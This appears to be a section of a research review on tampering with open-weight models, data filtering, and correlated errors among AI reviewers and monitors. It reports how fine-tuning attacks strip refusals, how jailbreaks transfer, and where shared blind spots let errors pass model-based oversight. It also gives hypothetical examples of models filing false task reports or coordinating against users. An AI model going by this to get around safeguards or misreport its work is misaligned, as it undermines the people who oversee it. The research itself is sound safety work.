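*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a broad exam. Every model, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

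They then built seven defences into three models. Four barely changed the average result of deliberate attacks on the two instruction-tuned models. Two others severely reduced the Llama models' abilities without stopping the attacks. The last, TAR, lowered the average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not help the other two models.

The defences did better against milder threats. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called CRL had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues tested another defence, Booster, on Qwen3-8B. When they limited the attack to a short training run with few harmful examples and tuned Booster against that attack, it cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods might help a hobbyist who weakens a model by accident, but they won't stop someone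 determined to remove its refusals.

Unlearning has a similar limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training when outside teams test them.

#### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the pretraining data keeps a model from ever learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. Their full pipeline found documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, then removed those that a small classifier flagged. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw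 no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, more than ten times what the earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics.

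Filtering didn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information. The tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about related but harmless biology, and the models were deliberately weaker than the best models of their size.

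Results from 2026 support filtering but show more of its limits. *DETER* (2026) summarises experiments that removed individual tokens from training instead of whole documents. Removing tokens kept more useful knowledge and worked better in larger models, but it was less effective when started late in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that predict how proteins behave. Filtering out viral data lowered the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements for viral proteins by 0.116, but no measurable gap remained after the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld data.

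Filtering training data protects a model only while the removed data, or the computing power to learn from it, is hard to get. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The benefit of filtering may also fade by accident when the filtered material is a type of output rather than a body of facts. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained on filtered pictures became more likely to produce unsafe images after fine-tuning on only safe ones. For a fully filtered model, the unsafe rate rose by about nine percentage points. Alder couldn't use filtering to prevent false migration reports in any case, because a model needs to know what a completed migration is to report one honestly.

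### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights argue that the access that lets people damage a model also lets them inspect and repair it. A research group that cannot afford to train such a model can still look for its faults directly. Han and Takahashi, at a Japanese public research institute, used published weights to make patches for derivatives of Meta's and Alibaba's models. Most of the repair methods in the earlier sections also came from experiments on open models.

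Openness also means users don't depend on one developer. The small firm can keep its copy running if Alder retires the model, raises its prices or goes out of business, and can hire anyone to fix it. The insurer can't do any of this, and Fable 5's customers lost access to it within hours. O'Brien and colleagues, who start from the risks of open models, also list transparency, research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits.

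*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restricting publication would leave much of the problem in place, because closed models also lose safety when customers fine-tune them. The loss is the same, but closed models are easier to repair. Alder can add a tested patch to every fine-tune on its servers and check the results, whereas it can only publish the patch for the downloaded copies, and the firm may never hear about it.

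## How models differ in their response to correction, and whether variety helps

Suppose Alder trains Alder-1, Alder-2 and Alder-Open on the same honest reports. False reports might nearly disappear from one model but only halve in another. If Alder knew which part of a model's training history caused the difference, it could predict how its next model would respond. The differences might also be useful. If Birch-5 and Alder-2 fail on different migrations, each could check the other's work.

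### The same correction, different results

The effect of mixing safety examples into a customer's data varies widely. *DataRx* (2026) tested several safety datasets on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Some datasets helped a lot with particular combinations of model and task, while others did little or made the model less safe. Hard safety examples worked better than easy ones on all three models, so choosing hard examples may also help with other models, even if the size of the benefit differs.

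Models within a family differ too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-4.1 to be harmful, then retraining them. The retraining reversed the harm fully in some cases and partly in others. Larger models were generally easier to corrupt, but after training on insecure code the middle-sized one was the most harmful.

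Two models can also look equally well corrected when they aren't. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared models that had been pretrained on different schedules and then all fine-tuned on well-behaved samples. The models' ordinary replies were about equally good, but prompts designed to draw out bad completions worked better on models from one schedule than on models from the other.

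### Pretraining the same model twice

Most comparisons can't identify a cause, because the models differ in size, data and much else. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removed most of those differences. They started with 75 models of one billion weights from another project, which had pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, with new starting weights and a new order of text each time. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered about 3,200 prompts that disguise a harmful request, 20 times each, and a classifier recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

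For every pair of models they then calculated how closely these failure rates matched from prompt to prompt, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models from separate runs on the same data were hardly more alike than models trained on different data. The data had more effect on the overall failure rate, accounting for about 49% of its variation, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. All three estimates have wide margins of error.

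Two repeats of one run, with the same starting weights and the same order of text, produced models that correlated with the original and with each other at only 0.844. Graphics processors introduce tiny rounding differences, which evidently grow over a long run. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, had no measurable effect. The particular run therefore matters, for reasons that a developer could not specify in a training recipe.

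These differences are easy to exaggerate. The most effective 10% of prompts against one model worked 93% as often against a model from another run on the same data, so the two models shared most weaknesses. The classifier also missed many refusals. Its average failure rate was 53%, which fell to about 28% after a check against human labels. Human labels on four models still showed a gap between runs. The largest models had only one billion weights.

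If the result holds for larger models, a developer that pretrains a model again from scratch should search the new model for failures, using the old list only as a starting point. The developer should also be wary of judging a change in training data using only one model per dataset. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model trained on each, they ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23% of the time.

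### Drifting back towards earlier behaviour

One explanation mentioned earlier for why fine-tuning weakens safety is that pretraining pulls the model back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this pull to the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a model as a compressor with limited capacity shared among everything it has learned. If the pretraining data is $k$ times larger than the post-training data, they predict that a little further training worsens the model's fit to the post-training data roughly $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and one billion of post-training, $k$ is 10,000. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one does most of the stretching.

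To test whether models resist correction, researchers saved three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the replies of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the replies of later ones. Training later copies on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers take as evidence of resistance. But the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and training loss also depends on how predictable the text is. If the later copies wrote more varied replies, that could explain part of the difference.

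A second test, by Ji and colleagues, is more convincing. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. Safety also dropped more steeply at first in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. The researchers tested size and pretraining volume in only one model family each and didn't follow any model through its whole training.

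Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives an acceptable reply. In the simplest version of their theory, a small step of fine-tuning changes $p$ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\left[-p\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-p)\sum_i b_i^2 + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,d_i\right],$$

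where $a_i$ is the probability of token $i$ in the model's acceptable replies, $b_i$ its probability in the unacceptable ones, and $d_i$ its share of the training data. The last sum is the pull of the new data. The first two form what they call the rebound force, which depends on how narrow the model's current replies are.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, its bad replies begin in ten equally likely ways, and the new data resembles neither kind of reply. If every refusal begins with the same token, the bracket equals $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.89$. If refusals also begin in ten equally likely ways, it equals $-0.08$, so safety erodes about eleven times more slowly. By this reasoning, the TRACE patch, which was trained on a single stock refusal, might lose its effect quickly if a customer trained the patched model again, though nobody appears to have tested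 this.

The formula also applies in the other direction, so a model with a narrow set of bad replies should be easy to correct. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a model that had lost its safety training would relearn it faster than it first learned it, and they found this in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this by itself, because the earlier correction must have had some lasting effect on the model. Their derivation assumes that training on one example keeps affecting other replies fairly steadily, which is plausible mainly for short training runs.

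Researchers have measured the drift and the faster relearning, but the cause of the drift remains uncertain. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji's account to individual training examples, which could help a host decide which examples to leave out of a customer's data. If such a filter worked in tests, a host could use it without knowing which theory is right.

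### How often models miss the same thing

Suppose Alder has two models check migration logs for false reports, and each model misses 10% of the false reports. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of false reports. If the second model misses 60% of the false reports that the first one missed, that share rises to $0.1 \times 0.6 = 6\%$. The second model is still worth having because it catches 40% of the first one's misses, but six times as many false reports get past both models as would if their misses were independent.

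The correlation between the two reviewers' misses is

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.56.$$

For any two reviewers that each miss 10%, the share that both miss is $1\% + 9\% \times r$, where $r$ is this correlation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 open models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing among wrong answers. In a second set of 71 models, it was 60%, compared with 33%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A customer who seeks variety by choosing models from different companies could therefore still end up with near-duplicates.

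They also tested 20 models on matching résumés to jobs. In a simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas random, independent choices would exclude only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some of those people may have been poor matches for the job, but anyone the models misjudged in the same way had no other firm to apply to.

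#### Developer and capability

Using a model from another developer helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points in the larger set of models and 2.2 in the smaller. Accuracy mattered more in the smaller set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often. In the larger set the increase was 5 points, slightly less than the effect of sharing a developer.

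Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with another measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so they used

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Their version also takes into account the probability that each model gives to every answer. For the two reviewers above, agreement is 92% and chance agreement is 82%, so $\kappa$ is again about 0.56. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even when they compared only models from different developers.

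Goel and colleagues left the cause open. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and an unusual architecture didn't seem to remove it. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If Alder used Birch-5 to grade its corrected model, Birch-5 could approve the errors that both models make.

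More recent studies differ on how much the developer matters. Josef Chen's company preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 15 models on two sets of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two replies.

| Study | Task | Error correlation within a family | Between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
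| Chen | Hard exam | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better reply | 0.40 (Gemini models only) | 0.42 |

By the formula above, two reviewers that each miss 10% and have a correlation of 0.42 would both miss 4.8%. In the judging study, leading models paired with weaker open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. At that correlation, if the weaker reviewer missed 30% instead of 10%, both would miss about 4.0%. A worse reviewer can therefore add more than a better one, though it would probably raise more false alarms.

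*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports similar results. Reviewers from a different model family shared as many errors with the model they were checking as reviewers from the same family did, and the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The combination whose errors overlapped least improved the most. It paired a model that often withheld a verdict with one that usually gave one. The study tested only six combinations, so this is weak evidence at best.

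#### Adding more models

Shared errors also limit what a crowd of models can do. If every pair of $n$ models has the same correlation $r$, averaging their answers is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that level, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an even higher average correlation, 0.77, when forecasting events, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

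Taking a vote among models has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting gained less than half of what it could have if the models' errors were independent. Mixing models helped more than running one model repeatedly, but no mixture beat the best single model.

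Knowing how correlated each pair of models' errors are isn't enough to predict how often all the models fail together. For example, if three models each get two of four questions wrong, they might all miss question 1 and each miss a different second question. Or one might miss questions 1 and 2, another 1 and 3, and the third 2 and 3, so that no question is missed by all three. In both cases, each pair of models shares exactly one mistake.

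| | Model A misses | Model B misses | Model C misses | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | Question 1 |
| Second case | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | None |

Chen measured how often models all fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Neither voting nor selecting one model's answer can solve a problem that every model gets wrong. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate the measured rate.

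Almost all of this evidence concerns questions with a correct answer, so it may not apply to false reports or unauthorised actions. Different models' failures could overlap less in those cases. In PatchBench, most of the worst failures appeared on only one model's list, and similar incidents at Anthropic had different causes. But the overlap could also be higher if developers use similar graders.

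### The case for building varied models

The studies above measure variety that arose by accident, but *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that developers should create it on purpose. Each leading developer now has a single constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants its model to have. The paper proposes that each developer instead train many kinds of AI on many constitutions. It claims this would reduce risk, make AI more politically legitimate, provide benefits that no single kind of AI could, and avoid locking in one set of values.

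The evidence on shared errors is mostly relevant to the claim about risk. Models with different constitutions but the same pretrained base could share many weaknesses, as Chang's models did when they came from one run. But those models differed only in the order of their safety examples, so we can't tell from them how much a different constitution would change.

#### When competition could make up for bad aims

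Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give conditions under which a user could do well even if every available model has the wrong aims. In their model, a user has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $y$, such as what illness a patient has. Several AI models have relevant information and talk to her before she chooses. Her own aims are a function $u(a,y)$, and model $i$ has aims $U_i(a,y)$. The main condition is that some mixture of the models' aims comes close to hers:

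$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and state. The weights $w_i$ can't be negative, $c$ is any constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error.

Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to her patient and drug B is worth 0.5, and each company's model adds 0.3 to the rating of its own drug. Company A's model rates the drugs 0.9 and 0.5. Company B's model rates them 0.6 and 0.8, so it would recommend the worse drug. The average ratings are 0.75 and 0.65, which are the doctor's own ratings plus 0.15 for each drug, so the biases no longer affect the ranking. Setting $c = -0.15$ makes the match exact.

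Collina and colleagues look at equilibria, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own model. They prove three main results:

- If the user talks to all the models, and a perfectly aligned one could have led her to her best action, she does about as well as she would have with that model.
- If she simply reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions without always picking the best, she still does nearly as well, provided that a perfectly aligned model could have taught her roughly how good each action is.
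- If she tries out every model and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about what she and the models know.

The first result holds because any developer could switch to a model that tells the user everything she needs, and she would then take her best action. In an equilibrium no developer gains by switching, so each already does at least as well as it would if she took that action. Her aims are close to a weighted sum of the developers' aims, so she loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with taking her best action.

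Averaging models can cancel their biases only if some of the biases point in opposite directions. Suppose every developer's human judges preferred confident reports, so every model overvalues announcing success by 0.3. Any average of these models has the same bias, no matter how many are included. Subtracting a constant from the value of every action wouldn't remove it either, because the bias affects only some actions.

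In an experiment on 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best mixture of up to 100 simulated models came much closer to the target judgements than any single model. But the target judgements came from a language model following a prompt, and the simulated models followed rephrasings of that prompt. Answers to rephrased prompts tend to scatter around the answers to the original, which makes the target easy to approximate with a mixture. A similar test used average human ratings of films as its target, which is better evidence, although rating films is very different from giving medical advice.

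### Objections to relying on variety

*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that having many AIs helps little if nobody can make any of them care about good things, because a thousand models could have a thousand slightly different strange goals. The page concedes that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might bargain for a share of the future on humanity's behalf. But it argues that developers are nowhere near that success rate, because an AI's goals emerge from training instead of being specified by developers.

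Collina and colleagues' argument doesn't require any single model to be good, so the two sides disagree mainly about how the models' errors are distributed. If training is meant to serve human interests and its errors are random, a mixture of many models will probably come close to serving them. No mixture will if every model errs in the same direction or has goals that have little to do with people.

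They also concern different kinds of AI. In the formal model, an AI can only talk, and the user makes the final choice. An AI that can act by itself doesn't have to persuade her. The equilibrium also covers only one developer changing its model at a time, so it doesn't rule out several models coordinating against her.

Variety also adds practical work, because each extra lineage, like an old version kept in service, needs its own tests, filter thresholds and fixes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, because vendors train on overlapping text and sometimes start from the same base models. It recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes.

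Variety may still make the worst case less likely. Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If everyone uses one lineage, everyone has a 10% chance of being affected at once. With ten equally popular and independent lineages, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, but each failure affects only a tenth of users. The average number of users affected is the same. Developers would have more emergencies, but they could move users to an unaffected model during each one. If the lineages share weaknesses, developers could have most of the extra work and still see several lineages fail together.

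### What testing can settle

This dispute is partly about values. Measuring how models' errors correlate can't settle who has the right to choose the values of a widely used AI, or whether one company should. Tests on current models also can't show what aims far more capable models will have. But researchers could test whether today's models have biases that cancel out by comparing the models' choices with those of real people on tasks that matter.

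It is much easier to find out whether a second model is a useful reviewer for a particular task. Alder could collect 200 migration logs with known false reports and have Alder-2 and Birch-5 review them separately. If Alder-2 missed 20 and Birch-5 missed 12 of those 20, the estimated overlap in their misses would be 60%, but the true figure could be from about 36% to 81%. Alder would need about 920 false reports to narrow that range to ten points either side of the estimate. It would also need some honest reports to measure false alarms, and would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.
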